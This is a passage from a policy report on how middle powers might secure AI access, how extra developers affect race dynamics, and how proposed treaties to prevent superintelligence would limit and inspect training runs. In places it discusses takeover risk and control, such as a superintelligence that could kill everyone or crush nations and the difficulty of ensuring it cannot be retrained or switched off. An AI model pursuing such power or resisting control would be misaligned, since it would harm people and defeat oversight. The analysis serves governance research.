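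Such a group could ask American developers and their government for a fixed notice period, say 90 days, before any cut-off, so that users would have time to move to another model. Members could also test new models together and pay for a shared fallback.

So far, governments have taken only small steps. Canada and Germany have their technology alliance, and after the cut-off Macron explored a system of trusted partners. Singapore started a digital programme in the Forum of Small States, which has 108 members, but it is meant for sharing experience rather than bargaining. The network of AI testing institutes is the most practical example, although the United States helped found it.

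Britain is one possible leader. Chatham House, a London think tank, raised the idea in an October 2026 article, *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* Britain's strongest qualification is its AI Security Institute, which could share its methods and results. That would give countries that can't hire a team like the institute's a good reason to join.

But Britain relies on the United States for intelligence and defence and was a founding member of Pax Silica, so Brazil and Indonesia might reasonably doubt that Britain would defend their interests against Washington's. Britain would be more credible leading a group that tests models than one that negotiates over access or chips. Sharing the leadership with India or Brazil would make it more credible.

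### Why members would leave

Middle powers want different things from AI. South Korea wants to sell memory chips, France wants customers for Mistral, and Indonesia wants investment in data centres. Brazil's Senate has passed a bill that imposes strict duties on developers, while Japan has no binding rules on general-purpose models. These countries could all agree that nobody should cut off their access to AI without notice, but they probably couldn't agree on what they would give up to prevent it.

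Washington could also break up the group cheaply. Suppose ten countries demand better access, worth $100 million a year to each, and the demand works only if at least eight of them refuse separate deals. If every dollar of benefit costs Washington a dollar, meeting the demand would cost it $1 billion a year. Paying three countries $120 million each to leave would cost $360 million, and the other seven would get nothing. Any member that expected this would want to be one of the three.

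The numbers are invented, but governments already make deals of this kind. The United Arab Emirates negotiated its own supply of chips, and after the June cut-off some in India wanted Washington to treat their country as an ally rather than change the rules for everyone. Beijing can make separate offers too, as it has with Brazil's Huawei partnership.

Shared testing is much harder to break up. If three countries split the cost of testing Kimi K3, each gets the full results for a third of the price, whatever the others do. A group could start with testing and add purchasing later, once its members had more reason to trust each other.

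### Would better domestic models help?

A country with a good fallback can turn down a bad deal. If India had a model six months behind the frontier, a threat to cut off Claude would worry its banks less, and its government could hold out longer in a joint negotiation. Countries that develop models would also bring engineers who understand them, which would improve joint testing.

The same fallback makes joining less urgent. South Korea would gain less from a shared emergency model than Indonesia would, but would probably have to pay more of the cost. Open weights also weaken the incentive to join, since any country can download Mistral's Large 4 without contributing anything. Mistral, Cohere and Sarvam also compete for customers, and each government would want the group to buy from its own company.

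Events so far suggest that stronger models would divide such a group more than unite it. South Korea and the Emirates have used their progress to strengthen their own positions, and both signed the San Francisco Declaration. This could change if the United States cut off access to chips as well as models, because countries with ambitious training programmes would then lose the most and have the strongest reason to look for other partners.

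There is perhaps a 5% chance that ten or more middle powers, including at least one of India, Brazil and Indonesia, will be negotiating jointly for access to frontier models by the end of 2028. A group of that size that tests models together, without American or Chinese leadership, is more likely, at around 25%. Another cut-off lasting months rather than weeks would raise both probabilities, especially if it affected countries that had already signed Pax Silica.

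## What more developers do to the race and to agreements to limit it

Each country that trains its own models adds a developer to a field that some researchers already consider too crowded. They worry most about superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at almost every intellectual task. If several developers race to build it, each may skip safety work to finish first. More developers could also make it harder to agree on limits, since every developer's government would have to join the agreement and accept inspections.

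### A race between equals

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of such a race, in which *n* teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, so the chance of disaster depends only on the winner's safety level.

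A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Skill matters less when µ is small, because a weak team can then overtake a strong one just by dropping its precautions.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning in place of a rival is worth *s* × *e*, so the gain is ε*se*/µ. The cost is the extra risk of disaster when the team would have won anyway, which is ε/*n* because all teams are equally likely to win. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

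*s* = µ / (*e* × *n*), up to a maximum of 1

With µ and *e* both at 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5, which gives a 50% risk of disaster, and five teams choose 0.2, which gives an 80% risk. With more teams, each is less likely to win, so it has less to lose by making its own AI more dangerous.

The table applies the paper's formulas at maximum enmity to two values of µ and three assumptions about what the teams know.

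| What each team knows | Risk at µ = 1, two teams | Five teams | Risk at µ = 10, two teams | Five teams |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 50% | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| Its own capability | 67% | 83% | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 83% | 10% | 22% |

More teams usually mean more risk, except when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one. Lower enmity also reduces the risk. If *e* falls to 0.5 in the top row at µ = 1, the risk drops from 50% to zero with two teams and from 80% to 60% with five.

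### Luck and the loser's precautions

In this model the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck to a race between two states. A state's chance of winning depends on its lead, meaning the difference between the two scores, and on how decisive a lead is, *m*:

chance of winning = 1 / (1 + exp(−*m* × lead))

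A lead of 0.5 gives a state a 62% chance of winning when *m* is 1 and a 99% chance when *m* is 10, so luck matters more when *m* is low. A state then gains less by cutting corners, which usually makes the race safer.

Luck also changes how the race is affected when states learn each other's capabilities. A state that learns it is far behind may give up, but two states that learn they are close may both drop their precautions. In one of the paper's examples, letting both states see each other's capabilities makes the race safer when *m* is below about 6 and more dangerous when it is higher.

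Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with the Cold War. In the late 1950s, the US Air Force believed Soviet boasts about long-range missiles and thought America was far behind. The United States had built 40 of these missiles by the time it learned, in 1961, that the Soviet Union had only four. Argentina and Brazil, by contrast, could have built nuclear weapons but knew how far behind they were and chose not to race.

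Another of their results matters more for followers. If both states test or use the technology, the loser's carelessness can cause a disaster too. Each state then takes fewer precautions, because its rival gets part of the benefit. In the no-information case with enmity at 0.9, precautions fall by up to 45% when the loser's precautions affect the risk as much as the winner's.

### Does the model apply to a country a year behind?

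The headline result, 50% against 80%, doesn't apply to Brazil or Indonesia. The model assumes a fifth team would be equal to the other four and win one race in five, and neither country's chance is close to that.

The version with public information fits the AI race better, because benchmarks show roughly where most developers stand. In that version, the leader's safety level is its capability lead over the runner-up, divided by enmity. If the leader's capability is 1.0 and the runner-up's is 0.7, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3 at maximum enmity. A third team at 0.4 doesn't change this unless it overtakes the runner-up. The leading American companies are one another's closest rivals, followed by the Chinese ones, so a better Korean or Indian model shouldn't make any of them less careful.

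*Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, reaches a similar conclusion for two states whose knowledge grows over time. A follower that is weak or only moderately hostile doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up, but a capable and very hostile one may gamble on an unsafe version. China is closer to that description than South Korea, which is an American ally, or Indonesia, which is far behind.

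These models assume a single prize, however. A follower could affect the race in other ways even if it has no chance of winning.

**Open releases.** Motif 3, K2 Horizon and Mistral's Large 4 are all open-weight, but Chinese developers have released models at least as good. The middle powers have therefore added little to what a careless developer or an attacker could already download. That would change if Chinese developers stopped publishing their best models, because Large 4 or its successor might then be the most capable open-weight model. K2 Horizon could have a longer-lasting effect if MBZUAI publishes the model's training data and code as promised, because others could then learn how to build a similar model.

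**Pressure to hurry.** A developer that trails the leaders can still prompt them to release models sooner. In January 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said OpenAI would "pull up some releases". R1 had come out about four months after OpenAI's first reasoning model. Motif 3 was five to eight months behind when it came out, so a middle-power developer could conceivably have the same effect. It would probably need to take customers or investors from the leaders first, and none has done so on a scale that would worry OpenAI. An earlier release also doesn't prove that a company skipped safety tests.

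New developers compete with the leaders for chips today, but their orders also help pay for more factories. Both effects are small so far. If companies match the government's money, South Korea's planned frontier project would cost about $7 billion, which is 1% of what Brookings expects five American companies to spend on capital projects in 2026 alone. Leicht's laboratory, with three million chips, would be large enough to matter. The Emirati campus already matters, but mostly because it will give American companies more computing power.

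Chips and trained engineers could let a country sprint if it later decided to race. G42's licensed chips, for example, would be enough for a run of 10^26 FLOP. No middle power has tried such a sprint, and it would be hard to win against companies with many times more chips. But the risk would grow if the leaders stopped, and followers' decisions would matter more as a slowdown held the leaders back further. Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) discusses commitments that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies made in September.

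### Stronger middle powers as a check on the leaders

More capable middle powers could also make the world safer. Forethought points out that if the United States dominated the world and its political system then failed, the failure would be global. Having several strong democracies would provide some insurance against this. They could also press the United States to keep its AI market competitive, try different ways of governing advanced AI, and demand that the leaders in the AI race slow down.

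*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) adds a reason to worry about a single winner, even a democratic one. An AI system strong enough to defeat other countries' armies would also give whoever controlled it enormous power at home. If a government raced in secret, few people could stop it from misusing that power.

It is less clear that building a model a year behind the frontier would help. If AI starts to automate AI research, the leader could pull further ahead each month, and a Korean or Indian model would soon be too weak to balance the leader's. If research stays slow enough for followers to keep up, power is less likely to become so concentrated in the first place. Domestic models are most useful between these two cases, when the leader has a large advantage but other countries can still run their economies and defences without depending on the leader.

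Middle powers have already asked for restraint. In *Statement*, Aguirre (2026) welcomed world leaders' calls for pacing and coordination at the UN in September, but wanted practical solutions to follow. The great powers have not provided them. Gideon Rachman's column *The trouble with the middle powers project* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the American, Chinese and Russian presidents agreed on nothing significant when they met in Shenzhen in November.

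Better models wouldn't have given the countries at the UN much more influence. South Korea's strongest leverage comes from its memory chips, and the Netherlands' comes from ASML. A country with a successful AI company might even ask for less restraint, because it would have more to lose from limits. Forethought also lists the dangers of having a larger number of powerful states, including war, fiercer races, and more countries able to misuse technologies such as engineered pathogens.

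### What a treaty would ban

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that thinks superintelligence built with today's methods would probably kill everyone, has drafted a treaty to stop anyone from building it. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, set three limits on training:

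- Runs above 10^22 FLOP need approval and monitoring.
- Runs above 10^24 FLOP are illegal.
- Further training of a finished model is illegal above 10^23 FLOP. This also applies to every model that exists when the treaty takes effect.

These limits are very low. At the chip speed and rental price used earlier, a run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 700,000 H100-hours and costs $2 million. A run of that size is a hundredth of Kaplan's ceiling for most of the Claude models released in 2026.

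The treaty would apply only to new training, so India could keep Sarvam 105B. The table shows what would happen if developers tried to repeat their training runs after the treaty took effect.

| Model | Estimated compute (FLOP) | Status of a new run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Curió 7B (Brazil), adapted | 4.2 × 10^21 | Free |
| SEA-LION on Qwen3-32B (Singapore), adapted | 1.9 × 10^22 | Monitored |
| Sarvam 105B (India) | 7.4 × 10^23 | Monitored |
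| A.X K1 (South Korea) | 2 × 10^24 | Banned |
| Sarvam's planned trillion-parameter model | About 4 × 10^24 | Banned |
| Motif 3 (South Korea) | Under 10^25, with experiments | Almost certainly banned |

Sarvam 105B is close to the limit, and its reinforcement learning after pretraining might have exceeded the separate limit of 10^23. A monitored run can also use only techniques on an approved list, so even a harmless idea like Chariot's shared alphabet for Indian scripts might need permission if the run were large enough.

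The treaty would therefore let Indonesia go on adapting models much as it does now, but it would end India's and South Korea's attempts to catch up. Their governments might accept that if Anthropic and Moonshot had to stop too. But American and Chinese companies would keep the better models they had already trained, so every developer behind them has a reason to finish its next model before the treaty takes effect.

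The treaty would also put the United States and China in charge, as the first members of its Executive Council, each with a veto. India has never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which it considers unfair because it lets five countries keep their nuclear weapons, and it would have a similar complaint about the AI treaty.

A higher limit of 10^26 FLOP would be easier to accept because it would not restrict any model in the table. But better training methods would soon make it too loose. If the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling sixfold a year, in about two and a half years a run of 10^24 FLOP will achieve what takes 10^26 now. Scher and colleagues use an older estimate of threefold, which gives a little over four years. Because of these efficiency gains, they also want to ban research that makes training much more efficient, a restriction they admit is normally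 a bad idea.

### What each developer adds to the inspectors' work

Under the monitoring described in MIRI's *Summary* (2026), a developer would send its code, data and an estimate of the compute to a new international body before a training run above 10^22 FLOP. The body could examine them under supervision. American and Chinese inspectors on site would both have to approve the run. The body could then check the model at set points during training and pause the run if the results were alarming.

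Each new developer would add runs to approve, code to read and staff to interview. It might also add a diplomatic problem. Sarvam, an Indian developer, would need approval from a Chinese inspector in Bengaluru, which India would find hard to accept after its 2020 border clash with China.

A country that ran imported models on its own chips would still face inspections, because chips that run a model can usually train one too. The treaty would move every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s into a monitored site. A ministry's standby copy of Kimi K3, on about 20 H200s, would exceed that limit. India's 38,000 subsidised chips, which belong to 14 suppliers, would need monitoring even if they ran only foreign models. A country that rented Claude from an American data centre would have no chips for inspectors to check.

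The limit of 16 H100s is meant to make secret training too slow. A cluster of that size would need about five years for a training run of 10^24 FLOP, but only 18 days for one of 10^22 FLOP. Someone could still try to link many small clusters, so inspectors would have to watch for that.

People are harder to track than chips. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the research they want to stop. National programmes such as South Korea's train more people, who keep their skills even if a programme closes. This may be the most lasting way new developers complicate an agreement.

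More parties also make it harder for each to trust that the others will hold back. Katzke and Futerman argue that the United States and China face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers that both hold back and races only if it expects the other to. Suppose holding back is worth 10 to a state if every other state also holds back and 0 if any of them races, while racing is always worth 8. The state will hold back only if it is at least 80% sure that all the others will, however many there are.

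Suppose a country holds back only if it is confident enough that all its rivals will comply with an agreement. If it has one rival and is 95% sure that rival will comply, it holds back. With six rivals, each independently 95% likely to comply, there is a 74% chance that all of them comply, so it races. If inspections raise its confidence in each rival to 99%, the chance that all six comply is 94%, and it holds back again. These numbers are invented, and the example exaggerates the effect of weak developers, because if a country a year behind cheated, the others would have time to respond.

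Leaving those countries out would also cause problems. According to MIRI, non-members would cost money to monitor, could attract researchers who want to escape the rules, and could undercut companies that follow them. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that a halt by the United States and China alone would hold until the next closest developer caught up, probably in a couple of years. Motif 3 and Large 4 have since shortened that time. At its recent pace, South Korea or France would need about a year to reach today's frontier if the leaders stopped, but its progress would probably slow without new frontier models to learn from.

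MIRI's proposed treaty would attract members by offering supervised computing power and technical help, and would deny chips to everyone else. Countries that refused to join could face sanctions, and the treaty would allow cyberattacks or military strikes on a superintelligence project as a last resort.

### A treaty without the superpowers

MIRI's treaty needs the United States and China to start it. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* considers what happens if they race instead. Middle powers couldn't win the race or stop it alone, but one could ally with a superpower and hope for the best, a strategy the paper calls the "Vassal's Wager".

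The wager succeeds only if the chosen superpower builds superintelligence first, keeps control of it, avoids a war with its rival and then respects its ally's independence. Even if each step had an 80% chance given the ones before it, the chance of all four would be only 41%. The ally would also have no way to make the superpower respect its independence.

A companion proposal sets out an alternative, in which middle powers begin a treaty themselves and put pressure on the superpowers to join. It would work in stages:

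1. Countries sign, but the treaty takes effect only when its members have at least 20% of the world's economic output and 20% of its population. This protects the first few from facing retaliation alone.
2. Members restrict exports of AI hardware and software to non-members and stop importing their AI services. They also accept inspections like those in MIRI's draft.
3. If a country outside the treaty crosses agreed red lines in AI research, all members raise their penalties together, from tighter export controls to targeted sanctions, a broad embargo and finally complete economic isolation.
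4. As more countries join, staying out becomes more expensive. Eventually one superpower joins, which leaves the other isolated.

In extreme cases, members could also treat dangerous AI research as equivalent to an armed attack and claim a right to self-defence. This is the least believable part, because most middle powers could not attack an American or Chinese data centre without risking a war they would lose.

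India would be very important to such a treaty. On rough current figures, the EU and India together have about 21% of the world's output and 23% of its people, enough to start it. If India stayed out, the EU, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Canada, Brazil and Indonesia would together have nearly a third of the output but only about 15% of the people.

The import restrictions would hurt members immediately by cutting them off from every American model for as long as the United States stayed out of the treaty. A country with a good model of its own could bear that more easily. But the treaty's training limits would stop it from building a better one, so it would have to make do with the model it already had or a downloaded copy of Large 4.

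The threat would be stronger with the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan as members, as with Leicht's "coercion shield". It would also work better early, because a superpower that believed superintelligence was only a few years away might accept huge economic losses to build it.

### Could Washington pick off the members?

The United States could tempt members away from a middle-power coalition one at a time, for example with tariff cuts, just as it could with a group bargaining for access to models. Nagy's *Why Defection Undermines Coalition Against U.S. Economic Pressure* argues that the same incentive to defect kept Japan, South Korea, Australia and Canada from resisting American tariffs together.

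A treaty against superintelligence would be even easier to break up than an access group. A country that left an access group could lose its access, but if the treaty succeeded, a country that had left it would be just as safe from superintelligence as the members and would also keep its tariff cut.

Dye (2026), in *The Chances for a "Middle Powers" Strategic Alignment Don't Look Good*, doubts that middle powers are ideologically close enough to hold a coalition together. GMF's *An Emerging Middle Powers Alignment?* reports that Elbridge Colby, a senior Pentagon official, said in July that they had no coherent basis for one. He may be right, but the US government benefits if middle powers believe him.

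MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) partly answers this by noting that rivals have often joined forces against a greater danger. Churchill, a lifelong anti-communist, supported the Soviet Union as soon as Germany invaded it. But an invading army is an obvious enemy, while AI companies offer investment, customers and useful products. Supporters of the middle-power treaty suggest heavy penalties for members that leave. They also argue that a government would be hard to tempt if it truly believed superintelligence would end its independence.

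The proposal depends on that belief, and few governments seem to hold it. Their arguments about sovereign AI mostly concern access and dependence. Unless that changes, Washington could probably break up the coalition before it reached its 20% thresholds.

### Helping the United States in return for guarantees

Davidson's *How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced during the intelligence explosion?*, published by Forethought, recommends something close to the Vassal's Wager, but with conditions. Middle powers would help the United States stay ahead of China and make sure they got something in return. The plan is mainly for Britain, the rest of Europe, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Davidson advises them not to build frontier models because catching up would be too hard.

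In the first stage, middle powers would try to keep their economic and military strength. They would host data centres, buy shares in AI companies and support American foreign policy, and in return demand the same access to the best models that American companies have. Access might be enough to keep them prosperous, because AI also needs factories, workers and local knowledge to create value, and most of these are outside the United States. If Washington refused, they would threaten to sell their chips and equipment to China instead. Later, they could demand a way to disable American data centres if Washington cut them off.

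The second stage is insurance in case they fall behind anyway. They would insist that any American superintelligence be designed to refuse orders to crush other countries. Washington might agree, since it could still become as rich as it liked. But the promise would be hard to make permanent. Inspectors would have to show that the system had the right design and that nobody could later retrain it, replace it or switch it off. The United States would in effect have to give up some of its military power to an AI, and Forethought accepts that this might seem insane to Americans.

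The first stage is more realistic than an embargo on the United States, and several countries have already begun parts of it. But it would speed up the race that the middle-power treaty is meant to stop. The Emirati campus will give OpenAI far more computing power than MBZUAI has used for its own models. A middle power that hosts data centres for the leading developers may therefore speed up the race more than one that trains a model a year behind theirs.

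The threat to turn to China is also hard to make credible. South Korea and Japan rely on American troops, and American export rules already restrict what they and the Netherlands can sell to China. India has its own reasons to avoid depending on China. Brazil could turn to China more easily, but it has no chips or chip-making equipment to withhold.

A smaller bargain might suit India and Brazil better. *The IAEA Solution*, by Stafford and Trager, models a pact in which the lagging country agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in exchange. For AI, a country could give up training above an agreed limit and receive guaranteed access to approved models, preferably as weights it could run itself. But this bargain would give countries a reason to start serious training programmes before negotiations begin, so that they have more to give up.
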